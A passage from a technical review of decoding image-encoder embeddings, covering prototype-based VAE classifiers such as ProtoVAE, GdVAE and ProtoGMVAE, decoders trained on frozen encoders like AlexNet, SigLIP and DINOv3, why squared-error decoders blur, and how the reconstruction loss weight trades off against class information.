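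The supplement to *ProtoVAE* reports an ablation of the loss terms on MNIST. The full model reached 99.4% accuracy. Without $L_{orth}$ it reached 99.2%, but the prototypes collapsed to the centre of their class. Without the KL term, accuracy fell to 58.8% and the decoded prototypes were poor. Removing both terms gave 98.9%, so the classifier needs the KL term only when $L_{orth}$ is present. Accuracy seems to fall when $L_{orth}$ spreads the prototypes and nothing keeps them near the data.

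For the black-box comparison, Gautam and colleagues trained the same encoder with an ordinary linear classifier and no other loss terms. They report that ProtoVAE did better on all five datasets, but their figures put it slightly behind on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (92.2% compared with 92.3%), a difference within the variation between runs. The largest gain was 0.8 points, on the sketches of QuickDraw.

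The researchers judged the diversity of ProtoVAE's prototypes by eye, using a two-dimensional map and the decoded prototypes, which included 2s with flat and rounded bases and sandals with and without heels. To test trustworthiness, they used heat maps, which mark the pixels that make an image similar to a prototype. They removed the half of the pixels that the map rated least important and measured how far the similarity dropped. On MNIST it dropped by 0.4% on average, compared with 3.4% for ProtoPNet, a model whose prototypes are patches of training images. On SVHN, ProtoPNet did better, with a drop of 5.4% compared with ProtoVAE's 6.1%. They also added pixels to a random image in order of importance and tracked the predicted probability. ProtoVAE's maps did better than ProtoPNet's on this test.

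These tests assess the heat maps, which depend on the encoder and the prototypes. Replacing the trained model's decoder with one that drew every prototype wrongly would not change the scores. The decoded prototypes were blurry, especially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Gautam and colleagues interpret the blur as a sign that a prototype represents the average of many images, but they acknowledge that the pictures can only be as good as the decoder.

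### Class prototypes and calculated counterfactuals

Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, gave each class a single Gaussian whose mean $\mu_k$ is the prototype. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each class from the embedding. If all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, the log-odds of class $c$ over class $k$ are linear in the embedding:

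$$f(z)=w^{T}z+b,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-\mu_k)$$

This makes it possible to calculate a counterfactual image, a version of the input changed so that the model's output changes, without a search. The user chooses the desired log-odds $\delta$. The nearest vector that has them is

$$z^\delta=z+\kappa w,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\delta-w^{T}z-b}{w^{T}w}$$

and the decoder turns it into an image. Suppose class A has the prototype (1, 1) and class B has (3, 2), both Gaussians have a spread of 1 in every direction, and the classes are equally common. Then $w$ is (−2, −1) and $b$ is 5.5. A query at (1.5, 2) has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% probability of A. Asking for even odds, $\delta=0$, gives $\kappa=-0.1$ and the vector (1.7, 2.1), which is equally far from both prototypes. A negative $\delta$ moves the query into class B.

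Haselhoff and colleagues offer a second kind of counterfactual, which moves straight towards the other class's prototype. The calculation is exact for vectors but not for images, because re-encoding a decoded image may give a different vector. Training includes a penalty for this mismatch. In tests on the digits 0 and 1, the correlation between the requested probabilities and the classifier's probabilities for the decoded images was at least 0.95. For smiling in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it was 0.81 to 0.89.

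The decoded prototypes of the smile classifier looked female, which Haselhoff and colleagues take as a sign of possible gender bias. Accuracy was 91.1% on women and 89.9% on men, but the figure for men varied by 1.4 points between runs, so the gap is weak confirmation. $w$ depends on the difference between the two prototypes, so a trait that both share does not affect the decision. If the smiling and unsmiling prototypes both look female, that may reflect the training photographs more than what the classifier uses.

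### A mixture fitted to the data

Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (*ProtoGMVAE*, WACV 2026) criticise ProtoVAE's loss and the placement of its prototypes. ProtoVAE multiplies each KL penalty by a similarity that is high exactly when the penalty is low, so the two factors counteract each other. Its prototypes also bunch together. When they trained ProtoVAE with 20 prototypes to separate odd from even digits, most test images were nearest to one of only a few prototypes, and most of the 20 decoded to abstract shapes.

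The formula for $L_{orth}$ may explain part of the bunching. The term is smallest when every pair of prototypes in a class is $\sqrt2$ (about 1.4) apart. Each prototype's Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so two Gaussians this close share about half of their probability mass.

ProtoGMVAE uses one VAE whose prior is a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, and the centres of the Gaussians are the prototypes. One branch of the encoder estimates $q(y\mid x)$, the probability that image $x$ belongs to each component $y$. Another estimates the embedding's distribution given that component. Training minimises

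$$-\mathbb E\log p(x\mid y,z)+D_{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\Vert p(y)\big)+\mathbb E_{q(y\mid x)}D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\Vert p(z\mid y)\big)+L_{pred}$$

where $p(y)$ gives every component the same probability. No prototype belongs to a class in advance. A linear layer learns from the $K$ probabilities which classes each prototype supports, so varied classes can have more prototypes than uniform ones. Of 100 prototypes for Fashion-MNIST, only 6 went to trousers.

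In the odd-and-even test, ProtoGMVAE's decoded prototypes included all ten digits. On Fashion-MNIST, the mean squared difference between an image and its best-matching decoded prototype was 0.0023 for ProtoGMVAE and 0.0076 for ProtoVAE, and ProtoGMVAE's was also lower on the other three datasets. Its prototypes within a class also differed more from one another, though bad pictures can raise this measure too. On SVHN, another model, PanVAE, scored 0.0265 because some of its prototypes were pure noise. Without them, it scored only 0.0022.

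ProtoGMVAE's pictures are more representative than ProtoVAE's but less closely connected to the decision. ProtoVAE determines class scores from the distances to its prototypes. In ProtoGMVAE, a branch of the network outputs the component probabilities directly, and the classifier uses only those probabilities, not distances to prototypes. Training encourages the probabilities to agree with positions in the space that the decoder takes its input from.

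Gaussians around prototypes can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of these Gaussians to define the region of familiar data, and uses reconstructions to help recognise images from outside it.

### A learned distance in an existing latent space

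Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl (2024), in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, trained the autoencoder first, on MNIST, and then trained a separate classifier on its embeddings. They used generalized matrix relevance learning vector quantization (GMLVQ), a metric-learning method that learns labelled prototypes together with a distance

$$d(z,p)=(z-p)^{T}\Lambda(z-p)$$

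The relevance matrix $\Lambda$ gives more weight to directions that separate the classes. An image gets the label of its nearest prototype. With five-dimensional embeddings, accuracy was 99.5% for distinguishing 0 from 1 and 94.9% for distinguishing 2 from 3, and the decoded prototypes looked like the right digits.

Veen and colleagues then grouped the digits 0 and 1 into one class and 2 and 3 into another. With one prototype per class, accuracy was 91.5%, and each decoded prototype looked like two digits superimposed. With two per class, accuracy rose only to 92.9%, but the four prototypes each showed a different digit, even though the labels did not distinguish the digits within a class. A blended image can therefore accurately depict a prototype that classifies nearly as well as two clear ones.

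Veen and colleagues also decoded the leading eigenvector of $\Lambda$, the direction weighted most heavily in the distance, and compared the result with the pixel difference between the two decoded prototypes. The cosine similarity was 0.965 for 0 against 1 but 0.539 for 4 against 5. They suggest that the lower similarity is linked to lower accuracy on tasks like 4 against 5. It may also arise because the decoder takes a position as input, and an eigenvector is a direction. Decoding the eigenvector alone produces the image for a point one unit from the origin, which need not look like the difference between two classes.

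### Accuracy and reconstruction compared

The first table gives accuracy on ten-class tasks. Gautam and colleagues trained the black-box model with ProtoVAE's encoder, and ProtoGMVAE also uses ProtoVAE's basic encoder and decoder design.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 99.22% | 89.95% | not tested | not tested |
| Black-box model | 99.2% | 91.5% | 83.9% | 92.3% |
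| ProtoVAE | 99.4% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| ProtoGMVAE | 99.1% | 91.6% | 82.0% | 90.0% |

Blanchard and colleagues attribute ProtoGMVAE's lower accuracy to a latent space that places similar-looking images close together, which makes similar classes harder to separate. On Fashion-MNIST, raising the number of prototypes from 20 to 150 lowered the reconstruction loss from 16.5 to 15.2, while accuracy stayed at about 91.5%.

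Haselhoff and colleagues retrained ProtoVAE with the same basic network as GdVAE, so the two models' reconstructions can be compared. Reconstruction error is the mean squared error multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | ProtoVAE accuracy | GdVAE accuracy | ProtoVAE error | GdVAE error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 98.7% | 1.51 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 76.8% | 2.69 | 1.18 |
| CelebA, gender | 96.6% | 96.8% | 1.32 | 0.71 |

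ProtoVAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 8 points lower here than in its own paper, so the choice of network and training matters more than the small differences between the methods. GdVAE reconstructs images better at similar accuracy, but its decoder also receives the class label, so a decoded image may look like its class partly because of that label and not the embedding.

### Does the picture explain the decision?

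Li and colleagues argue that explanations made after training come from a separate modelling process, which can produce several convincing but conflicting accounts of one decision. They claim their model's explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes". Later designs, including some outside image recognition, rely on the same idea. *ProtoX-AD* (2026), for example, explains a time series' anomaly score by decoding the nearest prototype.

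The claim holds for the prototype vector, which enters every class score in the model of Li and colleagues. A viewer, however, sees only the decoder's rendering of the vector, not the vector itself or the weights. In their results, one MNIST prototype decodes to a 2 but is tied most strongly to class 7, with weights of −4.82 for class 7, −4.14 for class 8 and −2.69 for class 2. Li and colleagues point out that the picture would resemble a 7 if its tail were hidden, but few people would guess the link to 7 from the picture alone.

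*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) reports a sharper conflict. Its model used four prototypes to separate the digit 0 from all other digits, with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decoded to a clear 0, yet the normalised weights assigned it 66% to the class "others". The twelve test images nearest to it were all zeros, and the model classified them correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed it. Someone who saw only the decoded image would think that similarity to this prototype counted towards 0. The case doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such conflicts, because it involves one prototype in one small model, and the experimenters had copied the prototypes from a deeper network and frozen them.

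The same paper also reports a ten-digit model whose prototypes were chosen at random and kept fixed while the rest of the model was trained. Accuracy was comparable, and the random prototypes decoded to sharp digits. The autoencoder had evidently adapted to the fixed points, so a sharp picture does not show that a learned prototype is meaningful.

For models that add up weighted squared distances, simple algebra shows why single pictures can mislead. Let $a_j$ be the difference between prototype $j$'s weights for two classes. The difference between the class scores is

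$$\sum_j a_j\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2=\lVert z\rVert^2\sum_j a_j-2z^{T}\sum_j a_jp_j+\sum_j a_j\lVert p_j\rVert^2$$

With fixed weights, the prototypes affect the choice only through the last two sums. Two sets of prototypes with the same sums would give identical decisions but could decode to different pictures. $R_1$ and $R_2$ reduce this freedom, but don't remove it, by keeping prototypes near the data. The algebra does not apply to ProtoVAE, whose similarity uses a logarithm. In GdVAE, the choice between two classes depends on the contrast between their prototypes, so a viewer needs to see both.

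None of these papers appears to have tested whether people understand the classifier better after seeing its decoded prototypes. The researchers inspected the pictures themselves or computed scores from them, and Gautam and colleagues answered "not applicable" to the human-subjects questions on their conference checklist.

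## Choosing the decoder and when to train it

Most of the classifiers described so far train their encoder and decoder together, but many encoders already in use have no decoder. Anyone who wants to inspect one must decide when to train a decoder and whether its training may change the encoder. The kind of decoder also determines whether missing information appears as blur, as a sharp guess or as variation between several pictures.

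### Three training arrangements

In joint training, as in AutoProtoNet and ProtoVAE, the classification loss and the reconstruction loss both change the encoder.

It is also possible to train the two networks side by side but stop the reconstruction gradient before it reaches the encoder:

$$L=L_C(f)+\lambda L_R\big(x,\;g(\mathrm{sg}[f(x)])\big)$$

The operation $\mathrm{sg}$, short for "stop gradient", passes the embedding to the decoder unchanged but treats it as a constant when training computes gradients. With $\theta$ for the encoder's weights and $\phi$ for the decoder's, this gives

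$$\nabla_\theta L=\nabla_\theta L_C,\qquad \nabla_\phi L=\lambda\nabla_\phi L_R$$

The encoder learns what it would have learned without a decoder, as long as nothing else links the two networks. A cap on the size of their combined gradient, for example, would link them, because a large decoder gradient would also shrink the encoder's steps.

The remaining option is to finish training the encoder, freeze it and then fit a decoder to pairs of images and embeddings. This works for any encoder that someone can run, including one trained by another company. Training the decoder alongside the encoder with a stopped gradient requires access to the encoder's training, but it lets a researcher decode images during training and see, for example, roughly when the encoder stops recording backgrounds. The decoder always lags a little behind the encoder, which keeps changing, but training the decoder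 for a few more rounds after the encoder is finished should fix this.

If AutoProtoNet's decoder correctly draws the white stove behind a frying pan, the embedding probably contains information about the stove. But the reconstruction loss trained the encoder to keep that information. An ordinary prototypical network, trained without that loss, might not keep it, even though the two models have almost the same accuracy. Joint training therefore can't show what an encoder trained without a decoder has learned. It suits people who want a more readable encoder and are willing to deploy it, even if it turns out somewhat less accurate.

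With a stopped gradient or a frozen encoder, the pictures reflect the encoder being studied. However, that encoder was not trained to keep the information a decoder needs, so the pictures may show very little. The decoder may also be the cause of a poor picture, as with the missing shadows in the example of the two face photographs.

### Inverting a frozen classifier

Researchers first inverted modern image classifiers without training a decoder. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), Mahendran and Vedaldi adjusted an image's pixels until its features matched a target, while favoring natural-looking images. They noted that training a second network to invert the first is complicated because many images can have the same features.

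Frozen-encoder decoders for large image classifiers began with *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015). Dosovitskiy and Brox accepted that their decoders would predict an average of the images matching an embedding. Their encoder was AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has five convolutional layers, which keep a spatial grid, followed by three fully connected layers, which discard it. They trained a separate decoder for each layer they inspected, using squared pixel error. A trained decoder took about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with about 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method.

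Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked much like the originals. The error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, but colours and the rough positions of objects could still be recovered even from the final 1,000 class scores. When Dosovitskiy and Brox set the five highest scores to zero before decoding, the picture changed little, so most of the visual information was in the small scores of the other classes.

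Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the higher layers were sharper but had lost the colours and positions. Someone who saw only those pictures might conclude that AlexNet discards colour. Inversion without a trained decoder can fail more completely. *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that reconstructions from CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text, often came out as a single flat colour. People use CLIP's features to recognise objects, so the features clearly contain more than that, and the inversion method must be responsible.

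To separate the information lost by the encoder from the limits of the decoder, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the same pair of networks again, this time letting AlexNet's weights change. Joint training gave much lower reconstruction errors for the higher layers, which shows that the decoder could produce better images from better embeddings. They interpret the gap as an estimate of how much image information AlexNet lost because it was trained for classification. This could be an overestimate, because joint training also leads the encoder to arrange information in a form this decoder can use, while a frozen encoder may keep details in a form the decoder never learns to decode.

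They also decoded points between the embeddings of two photographs. Points from the last convolutional layer decoded to a simple overlay of the two images, while points from the first fully connected layer showed one image morphing smoothly into the other. AutoProtoNet's embedding is a spatial grid, like the convolutional layer's, so its averaged prototypes may also decode to overlays.

### SigLIP compared with SigLIP2

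*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov et al., 2025) trains decoders on the outputs of frozen encoders to study how the training objective affects what an encoder keeps. It compares SigLIP, which learns only to match images with captions, to SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but also learns to write captions, fill in hidden parts of images and imitate the outputs of another copy of itself.

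Both encoders divide an image into square patches and output 768 numbers for each. A 224 × 224 image has 14 × 14 patches, so its features contain 150,528 numbers, the same number as its pixels. Unlike FaceNet, which outputs 128 numbers for a whole face, these encoders don't have to discard information to fit their output size.

Allakhverdov and colleagues call their decoder a reconstructor. It has four transformer blocks that combine information from different patches, followed by layers that enlarge the patch grid to the size of the image. They trained a reconstructor for each encoder, using squared pixel error as the loss, on 115,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and set aside 4,000 for validation. Training took 6 to 24 hours on three graphics cards, so many groups that could never retrain the encoder could still train a reconstructor. Before decoding, they scaled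 each patch's vector to length 1 because CLIP-style features sometimes have extreme lengths. The reconstructor therefore can't use any information that the encoder stores in those lengths.

The paper scores each reconstruction by passing it and the original through another encoder and computing the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. It does this once with CLIP and once with a larger SigLIP2 model. SigLIP2's reconstructions scored higher with both scoring models at all four image sizes, from 224 to 512 pixels. The paper charts the scores and tests the differences on 1,000 images. The largest p-value was $2.2\times10^{-4}$, at 384 pixels with SigLIP2 as the scoring model, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but p-values don't measure how large they are.

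Scoring the SigLIP2 family with SigLIP2 itself might have favoured that family, but CLIP gave the same ranking. A larger concern is that both scores measure similarity between embeddings, so they can miss changes in fine detail that the scoring models don't capture.

Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that training on image-based tasks makes an encoder keep more of the image. This is plausible, but the training data also differed. SigLIP used the English part of a web collection, and SigLIP2 used a multilingual part. SigLIP2 may also keep similar information in a form that is easier to decode. The reconstructor uses the whole grid of patch vectors, whereas SigLIP matches an image to a caption through a single vector computed from that grid, so details visible in the reconstructions may be absent from that vector.

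### A reflection that swaps red and blue

The same reconstructor let Allakhverdov and colleagues test whether a simple operation on the features has a predictable effect on the picture. They took 1,024 photographs and swapped the red and blue channels of each, which would turn a red car blue. They then looked for a single matrix $Q$ that converts every patch vector $f$ of an original into the matching vector $f^*$ of the swapped version:

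$$\min_Q\sum\lVert Qf-f^*\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad Q^{T}Q=I,\;\; QQ=I$$

The condition $Q^TQ=I$ makes $Q$ orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths and distances. The condition $QQ=I$ makes $Q$ its own inverse, which is needed because swapping the colours twice restores the original image. The problem was solved with the first condition alone, and the result was then adjusted to meet the second.

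For a single pixel, the swap changes $(r,g,b)$ to $(b,g,r)$, which leaves $g$ and $r+b$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $r-b$. Every orthogonal, self-inverse matrix likewise leaves some directions unchanged (eigenvalue +1) and reverses the others (eigenvalue −1). "Reflection" is therefore a more exact term for $Q$ than "rotation", which Allakhverdov and colleagues use. When they fitted a matrix without requiring it to be orthogonal or self-inverse, most of its eigenvalues still lay near +1 or −1, so those requirements alone don't explain the pattern.

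On new photographs, decoding $Qf$ gave almost the same picture as decoding $f^*$, the features of the colour-swapped photograph. $Q$ was fitted without the reconstructor, so the fit could not have exploited the reconstructor's errors. The evidence consists of example pictures, though. Computing the distance between $Qf$ and $f^*$ on new photographs would be a more direct test and would not need a decoder. If $Q$ described the swap exactly, swapping the colours in two images would not change the distances between their patch vectors, while swapping them in only one generally would.

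They fitted other matrices in the same way to dim the blue channel and to colour grey photographs. Colouring worked well for things with predictable colours, such as skin, grass and sky. The features of a grey photograph don't record the true colours, so the matrix added typical ones.

### Why squared error gives blur

Suppose a pixel is either black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely once the embedding is known. If the decoder outputs the value $a$, the expected squared error is

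$$\tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12(1-a)^2=\left(a-\tfrac12\right)^2+\tfrac14$$

The best single answer is $a=0.5$, with an error of 0.25, so the decoder outputs grey even though the pixel is always black or white. A decoder that picks black or white at random produces a realistic pixel, but its expected error is 0.5 because it is wrong half the time, with an error of 1 each time.

For whole images, the best single output is likewise the probability-weighted average of the images that share the embedding $z$, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image. Its error equals the variance of those images. An image $\hat x$ drawn at random from the same distribution has exactly twice the error:

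$$\mathbb E\lVert x-\mathbb E[x\mid z]\rVert^2=\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z),\qquad \mathbb E\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2=2\,\mathrm{Var}(x\mid z)$$

A blurred picture has a lower reconstruction error than even the output of a perfect sampling decoder, so it would be a mistake to choose between the two kinds of decoder by this error alone.

The blur shows where the embedding leaves the image uncertain, but a grey pixel may mean either that the pixel really was grey, or that it was black or white and the embedding doesn't determine which. We can tell these apart by drawing several samples, because a pixel known to be grey stays grey while an uncertain one changes between black and white. Likewise, if a cup could have been on the left or the right of a table, the average shows two faint cups and each sample shows one solid cup.

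Absolute error, which many recent decoders use as part of their loss, leads the decoder to output the median instead. If a pixel has a 60% chance of being white and a 40% chance of being black, the decoder outputs pure white. The picture is sharper but doesn't show that the pixel could have been black.

### Comparing the families

A plain autoencoder trained on squared error has a decoder that outputs the average of the images consistent with an embedding. In practice, a VAE's decoder does too. A VAE adds its noise before the decoder, so decoding the same vector twice gives the same picture. The noise makes a VAE better suited to prototypes and traversals, but its encoder is trained together with its decoder. If we freeze an existing encoder and train only a decoder on its embeddings, we get the same kind of decoder as Dosovitskiy and Brox's.

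A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains an image generator against a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. If real pixels are always black or white, the second network would easily detect a grey one, so the generator has to produce black or white. Dosovitskiy and Brox added a loss of this kind in a follow-up, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), because their earlier decoders produced over-smoothed pictures. The new pictures were sharper, but the decoder still returned only one for each embedding. In the pixel example, it might always return white. Its expected error would be 0.5, the same as the random sampler's, but the viewer would see a crisp white pixel with no sign of uncertainty, which can be worse than blur for inspecting an encoder.

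Some decoders draw samples instead. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (Nash, Kushman and Williams, 2018) uses an autoregressive model, which generates an image piece by piece and bases each piece on the ones before it. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent point out in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) that such models struggle with large images, and that most work with them stays at 32 × 32 pixels.

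Diffusion models can produce much larger samples. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps, and it generates a new image by starting from pure noise. If it also receives an embedding at every step, it can generate many different images that fit the embedding. Each image also depends on the starting noise, so a single image is weak evidence of what the embedding encodes.

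It's also hard to use a diffusion model's own internal space the way people use a VAE's. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, generated two images in parallel and inserted one layer's activations from the first into the second. Some layers mostly changed the structure, others the content, and others colours and surface detail. No single layer determined the whole image the way one compact vector does in a VAE or a basic GAN.

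An invertible network avoids guessing, because each of its steps can be undone exactly. One common kind of step splits the input into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and uses any network $m$ to compute

$$y_1=x_1,\quad y_2=x_2+m(x_1)\qquad\text{with inverse}\qquad x_1=y_1,\quad x_2=y_2-m(y_1)$$

If $x=(3,5)$ and $m(3)=4$, an additive coupling layer outputs $(3,9)$, and subtracting 4 recovers the 5. No two images have the same embedding, so the decoder doesn't have to average several possible images. However, the embedding must have as many numbers as the image. An invertible network also can't recover what another encoder has discarded, so an exact inverse requires the encoder itself to be invertible. Even then, the exact image for an averaged prototype may not look natural.

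An invertible network can also connect a frozen encoder to a VAE. Bordes and colleagues describe an earlier design by Rombach and colleagues (2020), in which the network models the relation between the encoder's embeddings and the VAE's latent space, and the VAE generates the image.

### What self-supervised encoders keep and discard

Bordes and colleagues built a diffusion decoder, the Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Model (RCDM), to study self-supervised encoders. These encoders learn from unlabelled images, usually by giving similar embeddings to altered versions of the same photograph, for example a crop and a grey copy. Researchers had often assumed that the embeddings therefore lose information about the properties being altered, such as size and colour.

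The encoders in this study have two parts. The backbone outputs 2,048 numbers, and during training a small extra network, the projector, converts these into the vector used to compute the loss. People usually discard the projector afterwards. Bordes and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model for each kind of vector from four self-supervised methods, and another for an encoder trained on class labels. They then generated several images from one embedding and compared them. The embedding probably contains the properties that all the images share and lacks those that vary.

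Images generated from a backbone embedding differed little from one another and kept even the animal's pose and size. Images generated from a projector embedding varied much more. Linear classifiers were also more accurate on ImageNet when trained on backbone embeddings (69.1% to 74.8%) than on projector embeddings (61.2% to 64.9%).

They also altered a photograph before encoding it. The backbone embeddings kept the object's size, the background colours and whether the picture was grey, but not vertical shifts. The projector embeddings seemed to keep size and lose colour. The assumption that training discards these properties was therefore largely wrong for the backbone, which is the part of the encoder that people use.

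The comparison with the label-trained encoder is less certain. Samples generated from its embeddings varied more in background and style, and Bordes and colleagues conclude that the encoder discards this information. But the samples also matched their embeddings less closely. When the researchers re-encoded the samples and ranked real images by closeness, the original image had an average rank of 1.00 to 1.16 for the self-supervised encoders and 5.65 for the label-trained one. Some of the extra variation may therefore come from a diffusion model that follows the embedding loosely. However, an encoder trained on labels places images of the same class close together, which would worsen the rank even with a perfect decoder.

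In another experiment, researchers started from a photograph of a dog in clothes and found the coordinates that were most often non-zero among its nearest neighbours, nearly all of which showed dogs without clothes. When they set those coordinates to zero, the decoder drew various clothes and no dog. This suggests that the encoder stored the clothes partly in separate coordinates. The researchers published few examples and judged them by eye, so it isn't clear how often this works.

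### Decoders for DINOv2 and DINOv3

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained decoders for large frozen encoders, mostly to build image generators that work in the encoder's embedding space. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders for SigLIP2, the self-supervised encoder DINOv2, and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden image patches. Their loss combined absolute pixel error, a GAN loss and a perceptual loss, which compares the features another trained network computes from each image.

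The next table compares these encoders with SD-VAE, a VAE widely used in image generators. The reconstruction score, rFID, measures how far the statistics of all the reconstructions are from those of the originals, so lower is better. Accuracy is measured with a linear classifier trained on the frozen features.

| Encoder | rFID | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
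| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | about 8% |

Among the three frozen encoders, MAE had the best reconstructions but the lowest classification accuracy. As with AutoProtoNet and the ImageNet autoencoder, reconstruction quality doesn't show which encoder classifies better. rFID also doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original, so a decoder can score well by adding realistic texture that was not in the photograph.

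The choice of layer matters at least as much as the choice of decoder. In *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained decoders for a 24-layer version of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They measured pixel error by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where a gain of 3 decibels roughly halves the squared error. Decoding only the last layer gave 18.93 decibels, while decoding the sum of the last 23 layers gave 27.03, or roughly a sixth of the squared error. Accuracy hardly changed, at 85.39% with the last layer and 85.24% with the sum.

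The summed features give much better pictures, but they would mislead anyone inspecting a system that compares last-layer embeddings. That system can't use details that exist only in earlier layers, so a picture decoded from the last layer alone shows more accurately what the system can use, even though it looks worse.

A decoder trained on a frozen encoder can also be fragile. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, studied a decoder trained on the average of 23 DINOv3 layers. Leaving a single early layer out of the average lowered PSNR by up to 3 decibels. When they trained the decoder on averages of randomly chosen layers, the drop was less than 0.5 decibels. PSNR for the full average rose from 27.04 to 27.52, but rFID worsened from 0.18 to 0.42. The new decoder drew better images from vectors generated by a diffusion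 model. These results suggest that a decoder that reconstructs photographs well may still draw a prototype badly, although the study did not average different images.

Their analysis also applies to traversals. For a small change $\delta$ in the embedding $z$, the change in the decoded image is approximately

$$\lVert g(z+\delta)-g(z)\rVert^2\approx\delta^{T}J^{T}J\,\delta$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the decoder's output at $z$. Suppose the decoder amplifies changes eightfold along one direction and leaves them as they are along another. A step of 0.1 changes the image by 0.64 along the first direction and by 0.01 along the other, although a classifier based on Euclidean distance treats the two steps as equal. The direction with the most dramatic pictures may therefore matter no more to the classifier than one whose pictures barely change.

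In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) trained a DINOv3 decoder for a narrow kind of image, coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. They represented the rule as the average difference between the output and input embeddings. They then gave this difference and a new input to a diffusion model, which generated a full set of patch vectors for the decoder, whereas Veen and colleagues decoded a direction as if it were a position. The decoded image therefore depends on what the diffusion model learned about such puzzles as well as on the encoder.

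### Which decoder for which question

The choice depends mainly on whether the encoder may change and whether the viewer needs one typical picture or a range of possible ones.

| Question | When to train | Kind of decoder | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can we build a classifier with prototypes people can view? | Jointly | Plain autoencoder or VAE | The encoder differs from one trained without a decoder |
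| What does an existing encoder preserve reliably? | After freezing the encoder | Squared-error decoder | Blur can also come from a weak decoder |
| What does an embedding leave undetermined? | After freezing the encoder | Diffusion model, with many samples | The samples may follow the embedding only loosely |
| How does the encoder change during training? | Alongside it, with a stopped gradient | Squared-error decoder | The decoder lags behind the encoder |
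| How much did the training objective discard? | After freezing, then jointly for comparison | The same squared-error decoder both times | Information may be present but hard to decode |
| What lies between known embeddings? | Jointly, if the encoder may change | VAE | Blur, and an encoder altered by the decoder |
| What is a sharp example of an image that fits? | After freezing the encoder | GAN or diffusion model | A guess can look like recovered detail |
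| Which image has exactly this embedding? | No separate decoder; the encoder must be invertible | Invertible network | The embedding is as large as the image |

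## Setting the weight on reconstruction

In the joint loss $L=L_C+\lambda L_R$, where $L_C$ may be a classification or a metric loss, the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly reconstruction changes the encoder. If $\lambda$ is too low, the embedding may not keep enough information for the decoder to reconstruct the image. If it is too high, visual detail can displace class information or distort the distances that the classifier relies on. AutoProtoNet's accuracy hardly changed at $\lambda=1$, but its embedding is large, and the same weight could seriously degrade a smaller one.

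### An example with two coordinates

In a hypothetical example, each input consists of two numbers. The first, $u$, has mean 0 and variance 100 and is irrelevant to the class, like the brightness of a background. The second, $c$, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and is independent of $u$. The encoder and decoder are linear.

Suppose the embedding has only one dimension. If it holds $u$, the decoder recovers $u$ exactly, but its best output for $c$ is 0, so the squared error is 1 and classification is at chance. If it holds $c$, classification is perfect, but the decoder's best output for $u$ is 0, so the squared error is 100. Training on reconstruction alone therefore leads the embedding to hold the nuisance $u$, while training on the metric loss alone leads it to hold the class $c$.

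The weight decides between them. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the classification loss be the squared error of predicting $c$ from the embedding. The total loss is then $1+\lambda$ for an embedding that holds $u$ and $100\lambda$ for one that holds $c$. If a share $p$ of the embedding's variance comes from $u$ and the rest from $c$, the loss is

$$L=100\lambda+p\,(1-99\lambda)$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so the best encoder always lies at one end. It keeps only the class when $\lambda$ is below $1/99$ and only the nuisance when $\lambda$ is above that value, which makes $\lambda=1$ about 100 times too high to keep the class.

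The threshold also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared error. Averaging over the two coordinates doubles the threshold. An 84 × 84 colour image has 21,168 numbers, so a weight of 1 on the averaged error equals a weight of about 0.00005 on the summed error. Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are comparable only if they define the error in the same way.

The two losses can also agree. If the nuisance had a variance of 0.01 instead of 100, both would select $c$, and the reconstruction error would be only 0.01.

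### More room, but distorted distances

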